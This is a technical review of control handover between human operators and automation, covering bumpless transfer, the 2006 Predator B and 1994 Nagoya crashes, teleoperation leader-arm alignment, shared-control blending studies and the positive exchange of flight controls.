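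*Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on design principles, argues that people judge a robot's competence by its smoothness, tempo and hesitation, and that these cues often override expectations based on its appearance. Smooth motion could plausibly make people worse at predicting failure, but the paper did not test this.

People can notice an error even when the robot carries on as if nothing has happened. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, a robot dropped a coffee capsule, mimed putting it in the machine, then closed the lid and brewed plain water. People reacted to 98% of the errors in the study, and to 64% of the actions that followed from an earlier error. However, a dropped capsule is easy to see, and people were reacting to mistakes the robot had already made rather than predicting them.

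How smoothly a robot moves is sometimes a useful cue, since one of the failure signals in *VLA-FAIL* works best on robots whose movements become jerky in unfamiliar situations. An operator who watches for jerky movement will catch some failures but miss those in which the robot moves smoothly but isn't holding the object it should be.

The evidence about fluent speech is even more indirect. Karnik and colleagues found that a robot's written reasoning often did not match its gripper's movements, so an operator who trusted the text could easily mispredict what the robot would do. No experiment appears to have varied how fluently a robot speaks or moves while keeping its success rate the same, and measured how well people predict its failures.

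## Motion and control settings inherited at the moment of takeover

An operator who correctly decides to step in takes over a machine that is already moving and carrying out commands. The table lists what a new controller, whether a person or software, inherits.

| Inherited | Can it change at the switch? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and momentum | No, brakes or motors need time to change them | The machine needs more room to stop than the operator expects |
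| Steering angle or joint positions | Not instantly, but the command can jump | The machine swerves or lunges |
| Grip force | Almost instantly | The robot drops or crushes what it is holding |
| Queued actions | Yes, software can delete them | The robot carries out an old plan |
| Positions of the new controller's own levers | Only if a person or a motor moves them | A lever commands something nobody intended |

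Software cannot remove momentum instantly. A robot arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs about 6 cm to stop if it decelerates at 2 m/s². But designers can prevent sudden jumps in commands.

### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers use the term "bumpless transfer" for a switch without such a jump. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) applies the term to turning a controller on, replacing it with another, and changing its settings while it runs.

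Cruise control is a useful example. Many machines use a proportional-integral controller, which in a car would compute the throttle command as

u = Kp·e + I

Here e is the error, the target speed minus the actual speed, and Kp determines how strongly the controller reacts to it. I is a stored term that grows while the car is too slow and shrinks while it is too fast. On a long hill, I grows until the car is back at its target speed. The error is then zero, and the throttle needed for the hill comes entirely from I.

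Suppose a driver is holding the throttle at 40%, the car is 1.5 mph below the target, and Kp is 2. If the automation takes over, its first command should equal the driver's last one:

2 × 1.5 + I = 40, so I = 37

If I is still 10 from an earlier flat stretch of road, the command will be 2 × 1.5 + 10 = 13, and the throttle will drop from 40% to 13% at the switch. The controller will recover, but perhaps slowly. If I grows by half the error each second, a constant error of 1.5 mph would take 36 seconds to add the missing 27 points. In practice, the error would grow as the car slowed, which would speed up the recovery.

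The stored integral term, I, can also be too large. If the controller keeps adding up the error while the driver is in control, I will grow by 45 in a minute, and the car will surge when the automation takes over. Engineers call this integral windup.

Tracking prevents both problems. While the driver is in control, the software compares the actual throttle with the command the controller would have given, and adjusts I to reduce the gap. It can close the gap completely at every step by recalculating I exactly, or close part of it each time. If it closes half, a gap of 27 shrinks to 13.5 after one step and 0.8 after five. A switch after one step would still cause a large jump, so *A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (2015) recommends waiting until the two signals are similar.

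Some controllers store several past commands and measurements. For these, *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends setting the target to the machine's current measurement and recording the person's command, repeating both steps until the memory is full. After the switch, the controller initially acts to keep the machine doing what it was doing.

Two controllers running side by side can still issue different commands. In *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025), two controllers run in parallel, and the software calculates a suitable starting state for the one that takes over.

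A smooth switch can preserve a bad command. In the example, setting I to 37 keeps the throttle at 40% even if the car should be braking. The guidelines in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* assume the machine is steady and on target, although they can be extended to other cases. But many human takeovers happen because the machine is doing something wrong, and an operator who has just seen a pedestrian needs the command to change abruptly.

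### Matching the human's controls

When a person takes over from automation, their controls must match the automation's last command. If the automation is holding the throttle at 40% and the person's lever is at 13%, the throttle drops by 27 percentage points at the takeover.

A motor can move the lever along with the automation, as the autothrottle does on the Boeing 737-300. Otherwise, the person can match the lever before the switch, or the software can count only the lever's movement after it:

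u = 40 + (lever − 13)

Relative control here adds a constant 27 to the lever's position, much as the controller adds the stored term I to its output. Pulling the lever back to zero therefore leaves the throttle at 27%. For this reason, relative control works badly for a throttle or a fuel valve, where a person needs to know that one end of the lever's travel means "off".

### The 2006 Predator crash near Nogales

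On April 25, 2006, an unmatched lever stopped the engine of a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection was using to patrol the Mexican border at night. The pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station at an Army airfield in Arizona.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes two nearly identical consoles in the station. The pilot normally used one to fly the aircraft, while a Border Patrol agent used the other to operate its camera. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly from the camera console. One lever had different functions for flying and for operating the camera.

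| Lever position | When the console flies the aircraft | When the console operates the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag | Narrows the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle, so the checklist required the pilot to move it forward before transferring control to that console.

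SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which quotes the NTSB's factual report, gives the account of a pilot who had taken over from a colleague at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards, one of his screens went blank, and when it came back, the data from the aircraft had frozen. He told the agent that he needed the camera console, and the agent left the station. The pilot then transferred control to it without using the checklist or matching the levers, later telling investigators that he had been in a "hurry". The camera console's lever was in the middle position, so the transfer closed the fuel valve and the engine stopped.

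The pilot noticed the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. On his original console, engine readings appeared on the main display and turned red when something was wrong. The camera console did not normally show them there, because a camera operator has no use for them. Another display included engine warnings but mixed them with other highlighted warnings in no order of priority. Every fault also set off the same alarm tone, and a technician in the station who heard it thought the satellite link had failed.

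The pilot could not easily tell whether the camera console had frozen too. The console was working, and the NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly worked out what was wrong. Instead, he shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would fly its preprogrammed route for a lost connection. Without engine power, it descended out of radio contact and crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

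The pilot's instructor was supposed to be in the station but was in another building. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, reports that when he arrived, he looked at the controls and pointed out that they were in the wrong positions. Someone who knew to check the lever's position could therefore have seen the cause of the engine failure.

Carrigan and colleagues classify the accident as mode confusion. The design made mode errors easy to make, but the pilot knew which console he had put in control. It is unclear whether he wrongly believed the lever was forward or did not think about it.

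He had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours and the Predator B for only 27. The NTSB states that the Predator A's console lacked this lever, while Carrigan and colleagues write that it had one that did not need matching. In either case, his time on the Predator A probably did not teach him this step.

The same thing had happened in July 2004 to an Altair, a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard. Its engine stopped after the crew switched positions and the fuel was cut off, but that crew restarted the engine.

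The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence. Contributing factors included the repeated console failures, poor maintenance and weak oversight. A logbook lists nine console freezes in three months, two of them before takeoff on the day of the accident. After the last one, technicians swapped the main processor boards of the two consoles, which might only have moved the fault to the backup.

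One proposal after the crash was to block any transfer between the consoles while their levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not assess it because Customs and Border Protection and General Atomics had not released the details. The NTSB recommended more generally that the aircraft's design prevent accidental engine shutdowns. Carrigan and colleagues also wanted a warning and a lockout, since even well-trained pilots make mistakes.

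Blocking the transfer would probably have prevented this crash, but the block would have to work when one console has frozen, which is when the pilot needs the other. If the software relied on old lever positions from the frozen console, it might block a safe transfer or allow a dangerous one. Comparing the new console's levers with the last commands the aircraft received would be better. The software could also keep the fuel valve open until the pilot deliberately moved the lever. Closing the valve gradually would not have helped, because the engine would still have stopped.

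### Path error when a driver takes over in a curve

A mismatch in a car's steering is especially dangerous in a curve. Consider a car traveling at 25 m/s (56 mph) around a bend with a radius of 400 meters. The automation might be holding the steering wheel about 6° from center. If the wheel returns to center when the driver takes over, the car will leave the curve in a straight line. Its distance from the intended path after t seconds will be about

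d = v²t² / (2R)

where v is the car's speed and R is the radius of the bend.

| Time with the wheel centered | Path error | Speed of sideways drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.20 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.0 second | 0.78 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.76 m | 2.3 m/s |

A car 1.8 meters wide has 0.85 meters to spare on each side of a 3.5-meter lane, so it would reach the line in just over a second. A driver who held the wheel at 4° instead of 6° would drift about a third as far, or 0.26 meters after one second.

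After a second of driving straight, the car points about 3.6° away from the direction of its lane. Turning the wheel back to 6° makes the car turn at the same rate as the road again, but it keeps drifting outward at about 1.6 m/s. To correct this, the driver has to turn the wheel past 6° for a moment and then ease it back, and may overcorrect.

These figures are calculated from geometry, not measured in drivers. Actual errors would depend on how firmly the driver was holding the wheel and how quickly they reacted. In most cars, automated steering turns the real steering wheel, so its angle already matches the car's steering when the driver takes hold. But the steering motor has been supplying the force that keeps the tires from straightening, and if it switches off suddenly, the driver has to supply that force at once. Reducing the motor's force gradually gives the driver more time, but it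 also leaves the automation with some control over the steering.

### Aligning a leader arm with the robot

Some operators control a robot arm by moving a similar, often smaller arm called a leader. The robot copies the leader's joint angles. While a learned policy is running the robot, a leader without motors stays wherever the operator left it.

Suppose the leader is 15 cm out of line when the operator takes over. If the software commands the robot to close that gap in one 20-millisecond control step, the commanded speed is 0.15 m / 0.02 s = 7.5 m/s. The robot's speed limits would normally prevent this, but the arm could still lunge at its maximum speed or trigger a protective stop. If the software spreads the movement over one second, the average speed is 0.15 m/s.

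Even at that speed, the robot moves 15 cm without a command from the operator, and it may knock something over. Other methods avoid this movement altogether.

| Method | What happens to the 15 cm gap | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute mapping | The robot closes it immediately | Sudden movement |
| Absolute mapping with a ramp | The robot closes it gradually | Unwanted movement and a delay |
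| Relative mapping with a clutch | The gap remains, and the robot copies only new movements | The leader's position no longer shows the robot's |
| Alignment before takeover | The leader moves to match the robot | The leader needs motors, and the operator may have to wait |
| Continuous alignment | No gap develops | The leader needs motors and must follow the policy accurately |

*KUKAloha* (2026), a system for controlling a construction robot, uses absolute mapping, in which each joint of the leader arm controls the matching joint of a much larger robot. The mapping is easy to understand because the two arms have the same pose, but it magnifies misalignment. If the robot is four times the leader's size, a 4 cm error at the leader's hand becomes 16 cm at the robot's.

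Hugging Face's *Isaac Teleop*, a guide to part of the company's open-source robotics software, LeRobot, includes both a ramp and a clutch. With a leader arm, the robot moves gradually to the leader's position at the start. With a virtual reality controller, the operator squeezes the grip to engage the clutch, and the software calculates

target = robot's position at engagement + hand movement since engagement

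The hand movement is zero at the moment of engagement, so the robot stays still. When the operator releases the grip, the robot freezes and the operator can move their hand to a more comfortable position before continuing.

The gripper, by contrast, closes in proportion to how far the operator pulls the trigger. If a policy was holding a cup and an operator used this interface to take over without pulling the trigger, the gripper would open and drop the cup. The software also limits each step to 10 cm, mainly to catch tracking errors. With 20-millisecond steps, this would still allow speeds of 5 m/s, so the limit does not replace alignment.

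In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two operators take control of a 21-joint robot hand while it was holding a drill or a bread clip, with 30 interventions for each task and method. Switching directly to the pose of the operator's hand often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger. With a relative method, the jump in the hand's joint commands was about 100 times smaller for the drill and more than 600 times smaller for the bread clip, and the robot kept its grip in nearly all cases. The one failure with the clip happened after the switch and was caused by the operator's actions.

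The relative method did worse in a separate test where the operators started in control and had to pick up the drill and press its trigger. They succeeded in eight of ten trials with the relative method and all ten with direct control. Li and colleagues explain that operators sometimes needed a moment to get used to the slightly different finger mapping. On a task with small parts, however, the relative method reduced failed grasps from eight to one over ten trials. Both tests are too small to settle which method is better for precise work after the switch.

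Several recent systems move the leader instead. In Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), motors bring the leader to the robot's pose before the operator takes over. According to Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection*, the operator pauses the policy, the robot holds its position, and the leader moves to match it. A second command switches off the leader's motors and gives the operator control. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* recommends turning this alignment off for devices with a clutch, which do not need it.

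Other systems keep the leader aligned with the robot all the time, so the operator can take over without waiting. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) sends the policy's commands to the leader and the robot at the same time. In *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), the leader arms follow the policy's targets, and the operator takes over by touching a grip. On a robot with two arms and a mobile base, one touch transfers the arms, torso, base and grippers together, so the policy cannot drive the base away while the operator is correcting an arm. Control returns to the policy only after a short delay, so a brief loss of contact does not hand it back by accident.

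*Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a system that runs the policy and the operator's controls in parallel but sends only one set of commands to the robot, so researchers can compare what the policy and the person would do. The comparison could also warn an operator about a large mismatch before they switch.

Matching the robot's measured position is not always enough. When a robot presses on something, its commanded position differs from its actual one, and in many robots this difference produces the force:

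force = stiffness × (commanded position − actual position)

If a robot finger has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per meter and its commanded position is 5 mm inside the wall of a cup, it presses with 10 newtons. If the software resets the command to the finger's measured position at takeover, the force falls to zero and the robot may drop the cup. The new controller should therefore start from the last command. Tang and Zhi reduce this risk by sending the leader the gripper commands as well as the joint commands.

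### Discarding queued actions

A robot with a learned policy may also have a queue of actions that the policy chose before the takeover. If 30 actions remain and the robot performs 50 per second, finishing them would leave the operator without control for 0.6 seconds. Saving them to run later is also dangerous, because the operator may have moved the arm or the objects by then.

*Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a general policy hands control to specialist policies for precise tasks such as inserting a connector. At every handover, the software deletes the queued actions and gets new ones from the new controller based on the latest observation. *RESETTLE* (2026) also describes discarding the policy's pending actions when a recovery system intervenes. These systems switch between software controllers, but the same reasoning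 applies when a person takes over, since the queued actions are based on a scene that the person is about to change.

Deleting the queue may not be enough if the policy is computing another chunk in the background. The software also has to reject that chunk when it arrives. With real-time chunking, the software must also stop using the old chunk to guide the next one. Otherwise, the discarded plan could still influence the robot after the operator returns control.

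The robot should usually keep the physical progress it has made. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten policies on a simulated robot arm, changing the scene either at the start of an instruction or while the arm was moving. When the change affected only what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera, success was 5.4 percentage points higher with a change during movement than with one at the start. Resetting the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction removed this advantage for every policy. No person took over in this experiment, but it suggests that an arm already close to its target can be worth keeping there, even when its plan is out of date.

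### Why a walking robot may be unable to stop

Once the queue is empty, the robot needs a default behavior until the operator's first command. LeRobot's arms hold their position, which is reasonable for an arm on a table, although a sudden stop could spill a drink. A walking robot that stops mid-step may fall.

A simple model treats the robot as a weight on top of a leg. To come to rest without another step, it needs support under a point ahead of its center of mass by

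distance = v × √(h/g)

where v is its forward speed, h is the height of its center of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot moving at 1 m/s with its center of mass 0.9 meters above the ground, the distance is about 30 cm. If its front foot reaches only 15 cm ahead of its center of mass, the robot has to take another step to avoid falling.

A safer takeover would leave the balance controller running and foot placement automated, and let the operator choose only the robot's speed and direction. If the operator commanded a stop, the robot would take whatever steps it needed to slow down.

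## Automation that keeps part of the control after takeover

When a walking robot's balance controller stays on after a takeover, the operator has only partial control. This works well if the operator knows about it. An operator who believes they have full control will misread the robot's behavior, because part of its motion comes from commands they did not give.

### The 1994 crash at Nagoya

On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing. The thrust rose and the aircraft's guidance switched to go-around mode. The crew still wanted to land, so the first officer pushed the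 nose down. One of the pilots then engaged both autopilots, which also started in go-around mode.

Two surfaces on the A300's tail raise or lower the nose. The pilot's control wheel moves the elevators, while the autopilot can also move the horizontal stabilizer, a much larger surface to which the elevators are attached. The first officer's control inputs and the autopilot's now opposed each other.

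| Seconds after the go lever | Crew | Automation and aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggers the go lever | Go-around mode begins and thrust rises |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots | Autopilots start in go-around mode |
| 15 to 32 | First officer keeps pushing the nose down | Stabilizer moves from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up, close to its limit |
| 44 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | Stabilizer stays at 12.3° |
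| 52 | First officer has eased his push slightly | Stall protection adds thrust, which raises the nose |
| 58 | Captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward | Aircraft starts to climb |
| 66 | Captain abandons the landing and adds thrust | Nose rises to 53° and the aircraft stalls |
| 100 | | Aircraft hits the ground |

At first the two inputs roughly canceled. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* points out that the first officer's push masked the growing imbalance. He apparently also pressed the switch that normally moves the stabilizer, but it does nothing while an autopilot is engaged. When the captain took over, the autopilots had been off for 14 seconds, but the stabilizer was still where they had left it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that he was probably unaware of the stabilizer's position.

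The captain had read the mode correctly and twice told the first officer that the aircraft was in go-around mode. But he may have misunderstood how much control pushing on the wheel gave them. The Commission considered three explanations for why he kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, may have thought the first officer had since left go-around mode, or may have believed from flying Boeing 747s that a pilot could override the autopilot by hand.

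The A300's design made it easy to believe that pushing the control column would always disconnect the autopilot, because in most modes a push of more than 15 kilograms did. In land and go-around modes, the same push moved the elevators but left the autopilot in control of the stabilizer. The manual warned about this, but it also described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot, which the Commission thought could confuse pilots.

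Airbus originally designed a sound to warn pilots that the stabilizer was moving. British regulators wanted the warning to sound less often during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by disabling it whenever the autopilot was flying. In the dark cockpit, the crew at Nagoya could have noticed the movement only from an indicator and two turning wheels beside their seats.

Crews had fought the autopilot in similar ways in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993, Airbus offered a software change that would disconnect the autopilot after a hard push in go-around mode above 400 feet. It labeled the change "recommended", and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. The Commission concluded that the change would have kept the aircraft out of this state.

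On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could move the stabilizer nose-down while a pilot was flying by hand. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first of two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. The autopilot was off, so a pilot who believed the aircraft was in manual flight was right about the mode but did not have full control.

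### How blending can make a robot stand still

Many robots share control by design, often through blending. The formula for the mixed command is

u = α·h + (1 − α)·r

where h is the human's command, r is the robot's own command, and α is the human's share of authority, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the operator commands 0.2 m/s to the left while the robot's policy commands 0.3 m/s to the right.

| Operator's share (α) | What the robot does |
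|---|---|
| 1.0 | Moves left at 0.2 m/s |
| 0.8 | Moves left at 0.1 m/s |
| 0.6 | Stands still |
| 0.5 | Moves right at 0.05 m/s |
| 0 | Moves right at 0.3 m/s |

With α = 0.6, the operator has most of the authority, but the robot does not move. An operator who thinks they have full control might conclude that a joint has jammed or the connection has failed.

The natural response is to push harder. If the operator doubles the command to 0.4 m/s, the robot moves left at 0.12 m/s. If the policy's next action chunk then goes left at 0.3 m/s, the robot triples its speed to 0.36 m/s, although the operator's hand has not moved. The first officer at Nagoya was also pushing against an opposing command that he may not have known about.

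### Who decides the operator's share

Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa generalized this kind of assistance in *A policy-blending formalism for shared control* (2013). They split the problem into predicting what the user intends and arbitrating between the user's input and the robot's by choosing α. The simplest choice is a fixed number, which is easy to explain to an operator. Other systems change α from moment to moment.

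The controller in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, which sets the share by its certainty about the operator's goal, helps people pick items from a container with a robot arm. It estimates the probability b of each of n possible targets from the operator's gaze and the arm's motion, then computes the uncertainty

H = −Σ b·log b / log n

The operator's weight is H and the automation's is 1 − H. The software uses these weights to choose a path, rather than to average two speeds. If all six items are equally likely to be the one the operator wants, H is 1 and the operator has full control. If one item has a probability of 90% and the other five have 2% each, H falls to 0.27. If the software assigns a high probability to the wrong item, the operator loses authority just when they need it to correct the robot.

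In a test with 20 people, this system needed an average of 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 for two other shared-control systems. Participants rated their feeling of control at 5.65 out of 7, even though the automation's weight averaged 0.68. They gave the 11.2-second system about the same rating, 5.80, though its automation had an average weight of only 0.23. The slowest system sometimes pulled the arm toward items the participants did not want. Participants rated their control over it at 3.10 and often called its behavior abrupt and unintuitive.

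The three systems differed in other ways, but the ratings suggest that people feel in control when the robot goes where they want, whether or not they are steering. So feeling in control is poor evidence that an operator knows how much control they have.

Another approach is to set the operator's share of control by the size of their input. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (Dinc, Heidersberger et al., 2026) describes a robot that performs learned assembly skills on its own while the operator's control device is still. When the operator moves the device, their share rises smoothly with the speed of the movement, so a gentle correction has little effect. This could be particularly confusing when the robot is on the Moon, because the operator sees the effect of a command about three seconds later. By then, they might have pushed harder and taken more control than they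 meant to.

### SAPS: blending a person with a pretrained policy

The share can also depend on whether the person and the policy agree. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared this with two simpler methods on a robot arm running π0.5. SAPS takes the policy's finished actions and combines them with joystick commands, so it does not require retraining the policy. With all three methods, the policy has full control of the arm's movement whenever the joystick is still. They differ in what happens when the operator moves it:

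- *Takeover* gives the operator full control of the arm's movement.
- *Equal blending* gives each side half.
- *Cosine* sets the operator's share by the angle between the two commands.

| Angle between the commands | Operator's share with Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 0.2% |
| 45° | 1.4% |
| 90° | 50% |
| 135° | 98.6% |
| 180° (opposite) | 99.8% |

The formula lets the operator override the policy when their commands directly conflict. But if the policy moves the arm right at 0.3 m/s and the operator commands 0.1 m/s in the same direction to slow it down, the arm continues at almost exactly 0.3 m/s, because the formula treats the slower command as agreement.

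The gripper follows separate rules. On the real robot, the policy cannot change the gripper for five seconds after the operator opens or closes it. In simulation, the policy stays locked out until it has switched its own gripper command twice. This helps prevent accidental drops, but an operator who does not know about the five-second limit could grasp a cup, hold it for six seconds and be surprised when the policy opens the gripper.

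Fourteen people used SAPS in simulation, and 13 of them also used the real arm, which they watched through a webcam. In simulation, they put cups on plates and objects in drawers, and with the real arm they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup. Zhou and colleagues did not tell participants which method was active. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Policy alone | Person alone | Cosine | Equal blending | Takeover |
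|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Time with human input, real arm | 0% | 100% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| Workload, simulation | – | 49.0 | 31.1 | 53.1 | 32.2 |
| Workload, real arm | – | 53.8 | 41.2 | 38.5 | 36.2 |

On the real arm, people succeeded significantly more often with each of the three methods than alone, and spent less than half as much time steering. In simulation, only Cosine's improvement was statistically significant. Equal blending did no better there than a person alone, probably because one task required a long movement directly against the policy. When the person and the policy have equal shares, opposite commands of the same size cancel out.

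These results support combining people with policies more clearly than they support mixing their commands. Takeover, which does not mix commands, had the highest success rate and the lowest workload on the real arm, and received six of the 13 votes for favorite method. Cosine did best in simulation, but it gives the operator nearly full control when the operator and the policy directly conflict. Zhou and colleagues statistically compared each method only with a person alone, so the ranking among the three is uncertain.

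The benefit also depends on how good the policy is. By itself, π0.5 nearly always failed at the tasks in the table. On another set of simulated tasks, it already completed 91.3% of the steps it attempted, and Cosine raised this to 94.9%, with human input 14% of the time.

One experienced user with quadriplegia also tested SAPS at home, using a controller he operated with shoulder movements. On the real arm, SAPS reduced his completion time by 15.5% with the same success rate. He still ranked controlling the robot himself first, both in simulation and on the real arm, and reported a workload of 27.5 without assistance and 37 to 44 with it. He had no training with SAPS and did not know which method was active, so practice or an explanation might have changed his mind. But Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants also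 preferred to keep control even when doing so did not improve their performance.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that SAPS does not estimate the operator's goal, the policy's uncertainty or whether a movement is safe, so a confidently wrong policy can pull the arm the wrong way. They also note that results depend on the operator's skill and timing.

Both blending methods can also steer the robot into an obstacle. Suppose the policy heads 45° to the left of a box and the operator heads 45° to the right at the same speed. The commands are at right angles, so Cosine gives each command half the weight, and the average goes straight into the box. The operator can escape by commanding the exact opposite of the policy's movement, which requires knowing which way the policy is heading.

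### Adding small corrections

A robot can also keep the whole human command and add a correction to it. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a "copilot" in simulation for tasks with less than a millimeter of clearance (*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*). They needed less than five minutes of recorded human control to build the simulated operator used to train it.

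Sixteen people tested the copilot on a real robot arm. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded a nut. The copilot increased success on all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nut, and participants generally reported less effort. In the peg task, it centered the gripper above the peg but let the person decide when to grasp. This division is sensible because the person keeps the decisions and the software handles alignment that is hard to see on a screen or feel through a controller.

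The corrections may still mislead people about their own skill. Someone who has only inserted pegs with the copilot might not know how badly they aim without it. Sha and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that people may move differently once they have assistance, although the training was based on the assumption that they would not.

### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the operator's command alone unless it would break a safety rule. It then picks the permitted command closest to the original:

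choose u to minimize ‖u − h‖², subject to the safety rule

Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed toward a wall, in meters per second, to its distance from the wall in meters. If the operator commands 1 m/s toward the wall, the filter changes nothing at two meters, but it reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s at half a meter and to 0.1 m/s at ten centimeters.

An operator who does not know about the filter might think the battery is dying. The robot would also never quite touch the wall, however long the operator pushed, which is a problem if the job is to press a button on the wall.

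A filter can change direction as well as speed. At ten centimeters, a command of 1 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s to the right becomes 0.1 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s to the right. The operator asked for a path about 27° to the right of straight ahead, but the robot moves at about 79°. The filter has made the smallest permitted change, but the operator may mistake it for a steering fault.

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested whether drivers find an earlier, gentler correction easier to accept. They built two filters for a car racing simulator. Both used the same neural network to estimate V, the smallest gap the car would have to the track's edge or another car if it drove as safely as possible from then on. A negative V means the car can no longer avoid leaving the track or hitting another car.

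The conventional "last-resort" filter does nothing until V reaches zero, then replaces the driver's steering, throttle and brake commands with the safest ones it knows. The "human-centered" filter limits how fast V can fall. It makes the smallest change to the driver's command that satisfies

Q(u) ≥ γ·V

where Q(u) is the smallest gap the car would have if it carried out command u first and then drove as safely as possible, and γ is a number from 0 up to 1. If V is 2 meters and γ is 0.9, the filter allows only commands that keep Q at 1.8 meters or more. It therefore starts braking a little before a sharp bend, where the last-resort filter would brake hard at the last moment. Neither filter can guarantee safety if the network's estimates are wrong.

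Eighty-three people drove with one of the filters or with no assistance. Compared with no assistance, the human-centered filter made driving safer and more satisfying, without reducing people's sense of control or comfort. Compared with the last-resort filter, it improved their sense of control, comfort and satisfaction, and was at least as safe. The way software corrects people therefore strongly affects their sense of control, and being corrected does not necessarily reduce it.

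The simulator had no motion, so drivers could not feel sudden braking as they would in a car. All participants also knew they might receive assistance, unlike an operator who does not suspect that a filter exists.

### Is sharing worth it, and does telling the operator help?

There is good evidence that people who share control with automation have fewer accidents or complete more tasks, often with less effort. The main risk is that operators draw wrong conclusions about the machine, but the evidence for this comes mostly from accidents such as Nagoya. People in the robot studies reported how much control they felt, but were not asked how much they thought they had or what they thought the robot was doing, so these studies cannot show whether participants would have understood a sudden failure. I think sharing control is worthwhile for precise or tiring work, as long as the operator can see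 what the automation is contributing and has a simple way to end it.

Showing operators how the automation is changing their commands probably helps, but these studies did not isolate its effect. Oh and colleagues displayed arrows whose direction and length showed how the filter was changing the driver's steering and braking. Both filters had the arrows, so the arrows cannot explain why people preferred one filter, and no group used a filter without them. Arrows are still better than a "shared control" label, which would be accurate in all the blending examples above but would not explain why the robot was standing still. A display for a blended robot could show three arrows, for the operator's command, the policy's command and the result.

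A warning also has to reach someone who is looking elsewhere without sounding so often that people want it removed. The turning wheels at Nagoya could not alert a pilot who was looking elsewhere, and the original sound went off too often. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission recommended an active warning when the stabilizer approaches an extreme position or keeps moving for more than a certain time, so most routine movements would not trigger it.

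Force feedback lets an operator feel a conflict without looking at a screen, but it doesn't show whether the resistance comes from the automation, a mechanical fault or an obstacle. The first officer at Nagoya must have felt unusually strong resistance in the wheel, but neither he nor the captain worked out where it came from. Long delays make the force harder to interpret. In the lunar system, delayed forces could make the controls oscillate, so Dinc and colleagues add damping that changes both the force the operator feels and the speed command the robot receives.

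Designers can also let a firm input end the sharing, so that operators get the control they already think they have. After Nagoya, the NTSB recommended that the A300's autopilot disconnect after a specified pilot input at any altitude and in any mode, according to the FAA. SAPS's Takeover method works similarly, except for the gripper. This rule suits an autopilot or a policy that is pursuing its own goal, although a person can also disconnect it by accident, as drivers do when they brush the brake. A safety filter should instead have a separate, deliberate off switch, because an operator who is about to hit something may push hardest when they most need the filter.

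## Procedures for stating who has control

Two pilots at the controls of one aircraft can misunderstand which of them is flying. Aviation prevents this with positive exchange of control, a spoken or signalled procedure in which both parties confirm who has control. The US Federal Aviation Administration set it out in a 1995 advisory circular, *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program*, after accidents in which student pilots and instructors had misunderstood each other. It has three spoken steps:

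1. The pilot who is flying makes an offer: "You have the flight controls."
2. The other pilot accepts: "I have the flight controls."
3. The first pilot confirms: "You have the flight controls."

The pilots also look to check that the right person is holding the controls.

The procedure prevents two errors. The first is that nobody flies, for example because an instructor lets go while the student is still waiting to be told to start. The acceptance prevents this because the instructor keeps flying until the student has answered. The second is that both pilots fly, because one has taken hold and the other has not let go. The confirmation lets the pilot taking control know that the other has heard the answer and given up control. The visual check catches a pilot who repeats the phrase out of habit without taking hold.

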